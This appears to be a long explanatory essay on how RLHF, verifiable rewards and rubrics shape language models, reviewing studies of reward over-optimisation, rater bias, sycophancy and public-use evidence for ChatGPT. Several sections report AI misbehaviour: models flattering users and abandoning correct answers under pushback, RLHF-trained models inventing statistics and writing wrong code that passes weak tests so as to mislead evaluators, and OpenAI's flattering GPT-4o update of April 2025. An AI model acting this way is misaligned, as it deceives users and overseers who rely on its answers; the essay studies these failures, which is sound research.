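Models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, coding and reasoning about images. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Training seemed to make models better at problems they could already sometimes solve, but they lost the ability to solve a few others.

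Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This agrees with the earlier mathematical argument that new abilities are more likely to come from demonstrations than from rewards.

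The main opposing paper is *ProRL* (2025). It argues that prolonged training lets models solve some problems that the base model fails even after a great many attempts, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). Training length is a reasonable objection to Yue and colleagues' conclusion, and they left open whether longer training would change their result. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) also cites the concern that researchers often stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to explore.

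Abdulsalam and colleagues studied the question in a small artificial language where they could check every step. They trained a model on single replacements, such as turning "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". They then gave it problems that could not be solved one replacement at a time within the length limit, and rewarded only correct final answers. The model learned valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

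The model's shortcuts were valid, it reused them on new problems, and sampling from the original model had not produced complete solutions to the hardest ones. This suggests that the model did more than learn to abbreviate replacements it already knew. The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary open language model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that such gains arise because training improves sub-tasks the model can already solve some of the time, which then combine into solutions it previously could not reach. As with the ten-step job described earlier, greater reliability on each step can turn a problem the model almost never solves into one it solves more often than not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a related argument for controlling the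 order of problems, because those that most require new reasoning otherwise provide no training signal.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) may be the most useful reply, because it predicts when each side will be right. The researchers trained tiny models on a puzzle in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer. When the pretraining data showed that switch in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer. But when models at the 1-in-232 level got four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

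Whether a run learned the switch depended on the expected number of groups of attempts in which the model switched and won at least once, which the researchers could calculate before training. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch, and about 80 gave it a 90% chance. A short run and a long run from the same base model could therefore support opposite sides of the dispute. These models had at most 85 million parameters, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a commercial assistant, but the dependence on early successes probably will.

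### Scoring against written criteria

Developers have also looked for rewards for tasks where no exact check exists. One option is a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. People or models write the criteria, and a model decides which ones an answer satisfies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to these tasks.

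OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, illustrates the scoring, although OpenAI introduced it as a test and not as training data. It contains 5,000 health conversations, with criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion has a point value, which is negative if the criterion describes a mistake. A language model marks which criteria an answer meets. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the physicians give 7 points for saying when to seek urgent care, 3 for asking the baby's age and −5 for recommending an unsafe medicine. An answer that gives the urgent-care advice but also recommends the medicine earns 2 of a possible 10 points.

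A physician can specify much more in a one-sentence criterion, which can state a reason, than by ranking two answers, which only records the preferred one. But the grading model can grade an answer incorrectly, and an answer can score well despite a mistake that the criteria don't cover.

### What people still supply, and what companies disclose

Each of these methods moves human work to an earlier stage, where people set the standards instead of applying them to every answer.

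| Method | What people supply | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Principles, sample critiques, some prompts, helpfulness comparisons | Criticise, revise and compare answers for harmlessness |
| AI labels | Instructions for judging and the choice of labelling model | Compare or score answers |
| Verifiable rewards | The choice of tasks, and many of the solutions and tests | Check every attempt |
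| Rubrics | Criteria and their weights | Decide which criteria an answer meets |

Machines can also do part of the work in the middle column. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, a model wrote both the users' messages and the answers. The researchers still chose the tasks, the models and the final test.

Companies disclose much less about how they combine human and machine feedback to train their commercial assistants. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (May 2025), a report released with the models, listed human feedback and Constitutional AI among the training methods. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) listed users, human trainers and researchers among the sources of training data, and reinforcement learning as a method for training the company's reasoning models. Neither card gave the number of human comparisons, the share of labels that came from models, or the share of training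 that used automatic checks.

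## Experiments in which raters' approval and real usefulness diverge

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first limitation it listed was that the model sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or made no sense. OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Demonstrations also misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while raters write down what they know. If a rater remembers the date of an obscure treaty and the model doesn't know it, imitating the rater teaches the model to state dates it doesn't know.

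ChatGPT was also too wordy, which OpenAI blamed partly on its trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and partly on over-optimisation. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review (2022) that the company's models had real capabilities but it was hard to know which of their answers were useful.

The reward model can mispredict raters' judgments, and raters can approve of bad answers. A more accurate reward model would help with the first problem but could make the second worse by reproducing the raters' mistakes more faithfully.

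### Training too hard on a reward model

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to rate a model's answers repeatedly during training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they trained language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

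The smaller model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first and then fell, and for reinforcement learning it closely followed the formula

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

R is the change in the gold score since the start of training, and d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, measures how far the model has moved. α sets how much the model gains per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the model moves further away. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Larger reward models had about the same α but a smaller β, so training could continue for longer before it did harm. The formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

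The best place to stop is where the slope of the gold score is zero, at log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at a distance of about 4.5, where it has risen by 1.8. It returns to its starting value at a distance of 12.2, and beyond that the model is worse than before training. For any values of α and β, the gains are all gone at 2.72 times the best distance. A developer cannot detect either point from the smaller model's score.

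Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They fitted a similar formula to results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. I find this prediction more convincing than the fit, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many sets of known results.

Some of the shortfall is due to chance. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error, and the two vary by the same amount. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects equally for quality and for errors in an answer's favor, so only half of the apparent gain is real. But true quality would still rise, though more slowly than the score. The gold score fell, so either the random errors were distributed differently than supposed here or the reward models systematically overrated some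 kinds of answer.

Training reward models on more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), other researchers have also found over-optimisation, with the same rise and fall, in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model.

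The gold model was only an imitation of InstructGPT's raters, and its labels were perfectly consistent, unlike people's. If raters tended to miss a certain kind of mistake, the gold model probably missed it too. The experiment therefore measures how far a reward model can drift from the source of its labels, but can't detect errors in that source.

### Errors that a confident style hides

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error.

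Six kinds of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while getting facts wrong or misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. This is probably because a refusal is obvious at a glance, while a false statement takes effort to find. Training on such scores rewards a model more for attempting an answer than for getting it right.

Even the crowdworkers who checked for specific errors were swayed by their general impression of an answer. To test their attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factually accurate, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

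In a second experiment, hidden instructions told models to write either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, or to use simpler or more complex language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of these texts, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them when the text was assertive. The cautious texts had fewer factual errors than ordinary ones by the researchers' count, yet the crowdworkers thought they had more. (Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

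Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with equally good scores. They rightly call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in many other ways. OpenAI warns on a help page that ChatGPT may express high confidence even when its answer is wrong.

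### Answers that agree with the user

Raters may also reward a model for agreeing with them or with the user. When a model agrees at the expense of accuracy, researchers call it sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4.

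To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons and had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using those labels correctly predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of winning a comparison. But its influence was modest, because no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also helped an answer win.

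The researchers also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers generally preferred the explained corrections too, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The tests were difficult because the researchers had picked each false answer as the most highly rated of 4,096 attempts and did not let the crowdworkers look anything up. But the crowdworkers were judging someone else's misconception, and people may well be easier to flatter about their own.

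A slight preference among raters for answers that agree with the user can make a model much more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the ideal result of RLHF is more sycophantic than the starting model exactly when the exponential of the reward gives more weight to answers that agree with a false belief than to answers that correct it. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every endorsement earns 0.1 more reward than every correction, a gap that would result if raters chose the endorsement 52.5% of the time. At InstructGPT's setting for the KL penalty, the ratio of endorsements to corrections rises 148-fold, and the ideal model endorses the belief 97% of the time. If the starting model endorsed the belief only once in 10,000 answers, the ideal model would endorse it about 1.5% of the time.

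Real training falls well short of that ideal, as it does for variety. Shapira and colleagues report that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. Even when the average reward favours corrections, a few extremely high-scoring endorsements can still dominate under strong optimisation.

Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but those kinds were present before it began. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds they measured became less common.

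*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers a good explanation for such conflicting results. The team tested 13 versions of open models from five families, before and after different stages of post-training, and found two behaviours with different origins.

Every base model tested gave weight to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and gave it more weight when it came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable. After post-training, models changed their answers less often, but mainly because they were more confident in them. In many cases, the claim still shifted their probabilities by at least as much as before. A simple count of changed answers can therefore make a model look more independent even if it gives users' claims as much weight as it did before.

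The second behaviour is giving in when the user objects to an answer. The base models mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The final post-trained models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. Naming a wrong alternative had a stronger effect. Post-trained models adopted it in 12–52% of cases when the user included it with the question, and in 61–100% when the user suggested it after the model had answered.

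Preference training didn't always make models give in more. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on demonstrations gave in most readily, and preference training reduced this tendency. In the OLMo 2 family, every stage of training made the model give in more. So the effect depends a good deal on the particular data and methods, and collecting better comparisons won't remove a habit that a model learned from demonstrations.

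These models were mostly small, dated from around 2024, and answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so their results may not carry over to the commercial assistants of 2026. Shapira and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that sycophancy can persist in the most advanced systems. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The problem probably hasn't vanished since then, but it is unclear how large it is now.

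Researchers have done less work on what sycophancy does to people. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticises the field for not evaluating how people perceive sycophancy. A study of users by Myra Cheng and colleagues states its conclusion in its title, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (listed in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, 2026). If sycophancy makes people more dependent, frequent use of an assistant is poor evidence that it serves them well.

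### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment on approval and correctness, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could compare people's judgments of a model's work with whether it was correct.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid more for accurate judgements. They used 250 questions for each task and did not tell the raters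 whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For the programming task, there weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This simple rule matched the students' judgements nearly as well as the students matched each other.

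| Reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easy programming tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators' final error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

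If accuracy stayed exactly the same, these figures give a rough estimate of how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Each extra approval of a right answer lowered the raters' error rate, and each extra approval of a wrong one raised it. For programs, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, about 8.4 of the 9.4 points of extra approval went to wrong answers. In the remaining case, raters approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

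The trained models' wrong answers had fewer visible flaws. Before RLHF, a model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence looked more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read, and could pass all of the three to five tests that a student had written. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the version from before RLHF failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

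Evaluators spent as long or slightly longer on the answers from after RLHF, and most individuals (71% to 90%, depending on the row) made more mistakes on them, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so an inability to learn doesn't explain the results either.

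The programming result is better evidence about weak tests than about human feedback, since no person's rating went into the reward. It is a useful warning that verifiable rewards can supply the "source of truth" ChatGPT's training lacked only if the checks are thorough. The question-answering results are better evidence about RLHF, but the model had just 7 billion parameters, and people with more time or expertise might have caught more of its mistakes. The study establishes that ordinary RLHF can have this effect, but not how often it has done so in commercial products.

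### Ways to help raters and correct their biases

Hosking and colleagues suggest improving ratings by using a selected group of trained people with an incentive to be accurate, or by combining several people's judgements, but they did not measure how much either would help. Giving raters more time evidently isn't enough by itself. In Wen and colleagues' study, the people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit and were told to do their best, yet that reward led to about the same rise in accepted wrong answers as the votes from Chatbot Arena.

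To correct for length, a developer could subtract a small amount from the reward for every token. The summarisation studies described earlier corrected for length only in the evaluation, so they estimate how much length had inflated the models' ratings but not how well a model trained on corrected rewards would do. The size of the penalty is also hard to choose, because some questions need a long answer.

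Shapira and colleagues propose a similar penalty for agreement, set just high enough to stop sycophancy from increasing while changing the result of RLHF as little as possible. This depends on recognising agreement reliably, and a crude version would presumably discourage a model from agreeing with users who are right. Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler method. Before the reward model scored an answer, they inserted an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The answers chosen this way were consistently less sycophantic than those chosen by the ordinary reward model. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the ordinary model's choices were sycophantic, compared with about 25% if a perfect judge had chosen from the same attempts.

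In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to help raters by pointing out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, then ranked several critiques of it, and OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the inserted bugs were, they could easily tell whether a critique had found them, and were less likely to be persuaded by a confident critique that had missed them.

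CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors from the pool that worked on ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

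The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more of these false alarms. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than the model did by itself. These results show an improvement in reviews, but they don't show whether ChatGPT becomes more accurate when its raters have such help. The critic might also miss the same mistakes as the model it reviews, because both came from the same starting point. Other aids for raters include debates between models and automatically written tests. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have tested few of these aids on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

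### What a win rate measures

A win rate is a sound measure of which answers people prefer under the conditions of the test. For some requests, such as a birthday poem or ten names for a café, preference is nearly the same as usefulness, because the person asking can see everything that matters about the answer.

Raters' approval is least reliable as a measure of usefulness when mistakes are hard to find, as they are in unfamiliar code or a summary of a document that the rater hasn't studied. A higher win rate could then mean fewer mistakes or better-hidden ones, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't show which. There was already a hint of this with InstructGPT, which raters preferred to the supervised model even though it invented more information.

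Distinguishing approval from usefulness requires a second measure that the model was not trained to do well on, such as thorough tests or the judgment of experts with enough time. Wen and colleagues' most informative figure was the share of wrong answers that people accepted. If approval rises and that share stays level or falls, the model has probably become more useful. If both rise but accuracy doesn't, people have become worse at telling when to rely on the model.

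## Evidence from ChatGPT in public use

Public use provides some ways to check ratings against what happens when people use ChatGPT's answers. A rater moves on after judging an answer, but someone who asked for a program has to run it, and someone who keeps getting bad advice can stop asking. Researchers can therefore study whether people return, finish their tasks and do better work.

Growth in ChatGPT's use doesn't show how much human feedback contributed, because OpenAI has changed the product's base models, post-training and features since 2022.

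### Whether people come back

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors worked at OpenAI, reports how many messages people sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The service had more than 100 million weekly users a year after launch and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. In every group of users who joined in the same quarter, daily messages per weekly user also rose over time. Chatterji and colleagues think this happened because the models improved and users gradually discovered new things to do with them. Feedback training may have contributed to the improvement in the models, but users could discover new uses even if the models stayed the same.

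The average number of messages per weekly user leaves out everyone who has quit, so it can rise just because light users leave. The total number of messages from the earliest users is better evidence, because it doesn't rise when people quit. That total fell somewhat during 2023, began to grow again in late 2024 and was higher than ever by mid-2025. Satisfaction surveys also leave out people who have quit. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey that included 139 ChatGPT users, found that longer-term users were slightly more satisfied, perhaps because dissatisfied users had already left.

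Return visits are also an imperfect sign of usefulness. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that users of one research assistant came back 62.3% of the time after a report that a language model had judged high-quality, and 54.7% of the time after one it had judged low-quality. Quality seems to have affected whether people returned, but most did so even after a low-quality report.

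*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examined which features of undergraduates' conversations predicted heavier use from week to week. Use grew less when students had to rephrase a request that ChatGPT had misunderstood, which suggests that following instructions well keeps people coming back. Use also grew less when ChatGPT stated its limitations, so training a model to maximise return visits might make it less likely to disclose them.

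### Why ChatGPT spread when earlier models had not

ChatGPT had more than a million registered users within five days of its release. By some estimates it reached 100 million in January 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). This surprised the people who built it, four of whom Heaven interviewed for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023). Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, said the team didn't understand what was driving ChatGPT's popularity. The same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said their raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from ChatGPT's.

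The launch of ChatGPT does not isolate the effect of feedback training, because InstructGPT, an earlier model available to developers, had also been through RLHF. InstructGPT had been on sale for months without becoming a mass product, so feedback training alone was not enough to create one. The most visible change in November 2022 was that anyone could use such a model for free by typing into a chat box.

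Human feedback may still have been necessary. To find out, OpenAI would have had to offer a base model through the same free chat page, and it didn't. Even with a hidden prompt like URIAL, a base model would probably have struggled with follow-up questions. That would have been a serious handicap if Schulman was right that part of ChatGPT's appeal was that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth.

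OpenAI had also changed the training. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said that it came from the same language model as InstructGPT (presumably a later version than those in the 2022 paper, which came from GPT-3). He said that OpenAI had added conversational data and that this had "a big positive impact". Raters had written or ranked much of that data, so some of the benefit of the chat format came from a new kind of human feedback.

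Feedback may also have made OpenAI more willing to release the model publicly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, told Heaven that training on human preferences had taught ChatGPT to refuse many requests. She also said that GPT-3.5 already produced every kind of unwanted output that ChatGPT did, so the risk seemed acceptable for a research preview.

ChatGPT probably spread so quickly mostly because the free chat page let people use it without an API account and with less technical skill. Feedback training better explains why so many of those who tried it got something usable on their first attempt. The builders' account supports both explanations but can't show how much each mattered.

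### Trials on work tasks

People who choose to use ChatGPT may differ from people who don't, so comparing their work gives only weak evidence of what ChatGPT contributed. Randomised trials avoid this problem because researchers assign access at random.

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang ran an experiment with 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, for *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Each completed two writing tasks based on their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email, and earned a bonus for good work. Between the tasks, half of them signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were allowed to use it on the second. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups spent similar effort on signing up.

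The control group spent an average of 27 minutes on the second task. Access to ChatGPT cut this by 11 minutes, or 40%. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing which group it came from, and the ChatGPT group's grades were 18% higher. Participants who had done badly on the first task improved the most. The effect on people who used ChatGPT was probably larger than these averages, because about a fifth of the ChatGPT group didn't use it and some of the control group did.

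Most participants submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, and those who spent longer editing did not get better grades. So the quality result is largely a comparison between ChatGPT's writing and the participants' own. Some of the doubts about raters' approval also apply to the graders' approval, since Noy and Zhang chose tasks that did not demand precise factual accuracy. They expected fact-checking to reduce the time saved in real jobs.

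The follow-up survey results are harder to explain by persuasive style. Two weeks later, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used it in their jobs in the previous week, compared with 18% of the control group. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%. Most people in both groups still weren't using it, and about a third of non-users said it wasn't useful in their work, mostly because it lacked information about their particular company or customers.

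*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that laboratory experiments are better at isolating causes, while field experiments are better at capturing how people actually work. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues report one of the largest of the newer field experiments, a six-month trial with 7,137 workers in several industries. Half of them received Microsoft's Copilot, an AI tool built into the programs they already used for email and documents. Copilot isn't ChatGPT, and its integration with office software is a large part of what the trial tested.

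Chatbots probably save much less time across a whole job than on a task chosen to suit them. Fortune (2025) describes a study of Danish employment records in which workers who used chatbots saved 3% of their time on average. This could be consistent with Noy and Zhang's 40%, because a worker who saves 40% of the time on tasks that take up 7.5% of the week saves 3% overall. The Danish study was not a randomised trial, so it is weaker evidence about cause.

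These trials measure the value of a whole product compared with working without it. To measure what human feedback contributes, they would have needed a third group that used the same interface with a base model and a good prompt, and none of them had one.

### Public voting on chatbots

On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, visitors enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the one they prefer or declare a tie. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

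Unlike InstructGPT's raters, visitors know what they meant by their requests. But they don't have to check the answers, and the votes don't show whether they later used either one.

Voters also respond to presentation. In July 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini did surprisingly well on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes this partly to its distinctive lists and line breaks, and partly to a rival, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refusing slightly too many requests. The following month, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, introduced a correction for style in *Does style matter?* (2024). It added differences in length and formatting to the formula used to explain the votes, so that a model's score estimates its strength apart from style.

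The correction measures length differences in proportion to the total length of both answers. If one has 500 tokens and the other 520, the difference is 2% of the total. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is 33%. Length had about eight times as much effect as lists, the next most important feature. Some rankings changed considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
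| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The correction may remove too much. LMSYS acknowledged that a long answer is sometimes better because it is long, for example when it works through a reasoning problem step by step. The correction also did not cover refusals or tone, so it can remove too little. After newer models became more expressive, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended it to emoji and emotional tone. Arena cautioned that this version could also remove too much, because a positive tone may go with better answers.

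*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported a different problem. A few developers had tested many unreleased versions on the site and revealed only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Each score depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes, so the best of 27 is likely to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good.

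They tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. That gap is well within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. It is less clear how much a company could gain in practice, because the paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 versions in another.

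Companies whose models appear on the site also receive visitors' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. In their experiment, a model fine-tuned without Arena data had a win rate of 23.5% on a test drawn from the site, which rose to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the fine-tuning examples. The gains on other tasks were limited. This resembles over-optimisation of a reward model, except that the developer is optimising for the voters on one website.

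Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed one of them too rarely. They therefore have a stake in the criticism, but the statistical point about choosing the best score holds regardless. The votes can still show large differences in what visitors like. They are poor evidence about the effect of feedback training, because the systems being compared also differ in their base models and in many other ways.

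### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' reactions can also become part of the training, which makes them less useful as an independent check. OpenAI learned this from an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It published a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, followed by the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025.

By then, human comparisons were one of several influences. OpenAI fine-tuned its models on ideal answers written by people or by existing models, then used reinforcement learning with rewards from a variety of sources. The rewards were based on whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. The relative weights of these rewards determined how the model behaved.

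The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But the people who press these buttons are self-selected. Users of the research assistant mentioned earlier rated fewer than 2% of its reports this way. The update was also meant to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data.

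Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they had not specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.

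OpenAI chose to release the model on the strength of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' unease. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that accompany every request, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

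OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and two changes each add 0.6 points to the flattering answer. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.4 points. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to push the model towards flattery, even though the primary signal still scores it 1 point lower. This would explain why each change could look beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

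The reports don't prove that the thumbs data caused the problem. OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part", that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. The shorter report also says OpenAI already used thumbs feedback to teach its models, so the new element was probably its use as a separate reward. Retraining the model without that reward would be a stronger test, but neither report mentions doing so. The explanation does fit the laboratory finding that raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user.

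The failure of the A/B tests is easier to explain. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' immediate approval, and in the tests it partly measured that same approval, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' preferences between answers. The expert testers relied less on this measure because they judged the model by how it ought to behave.

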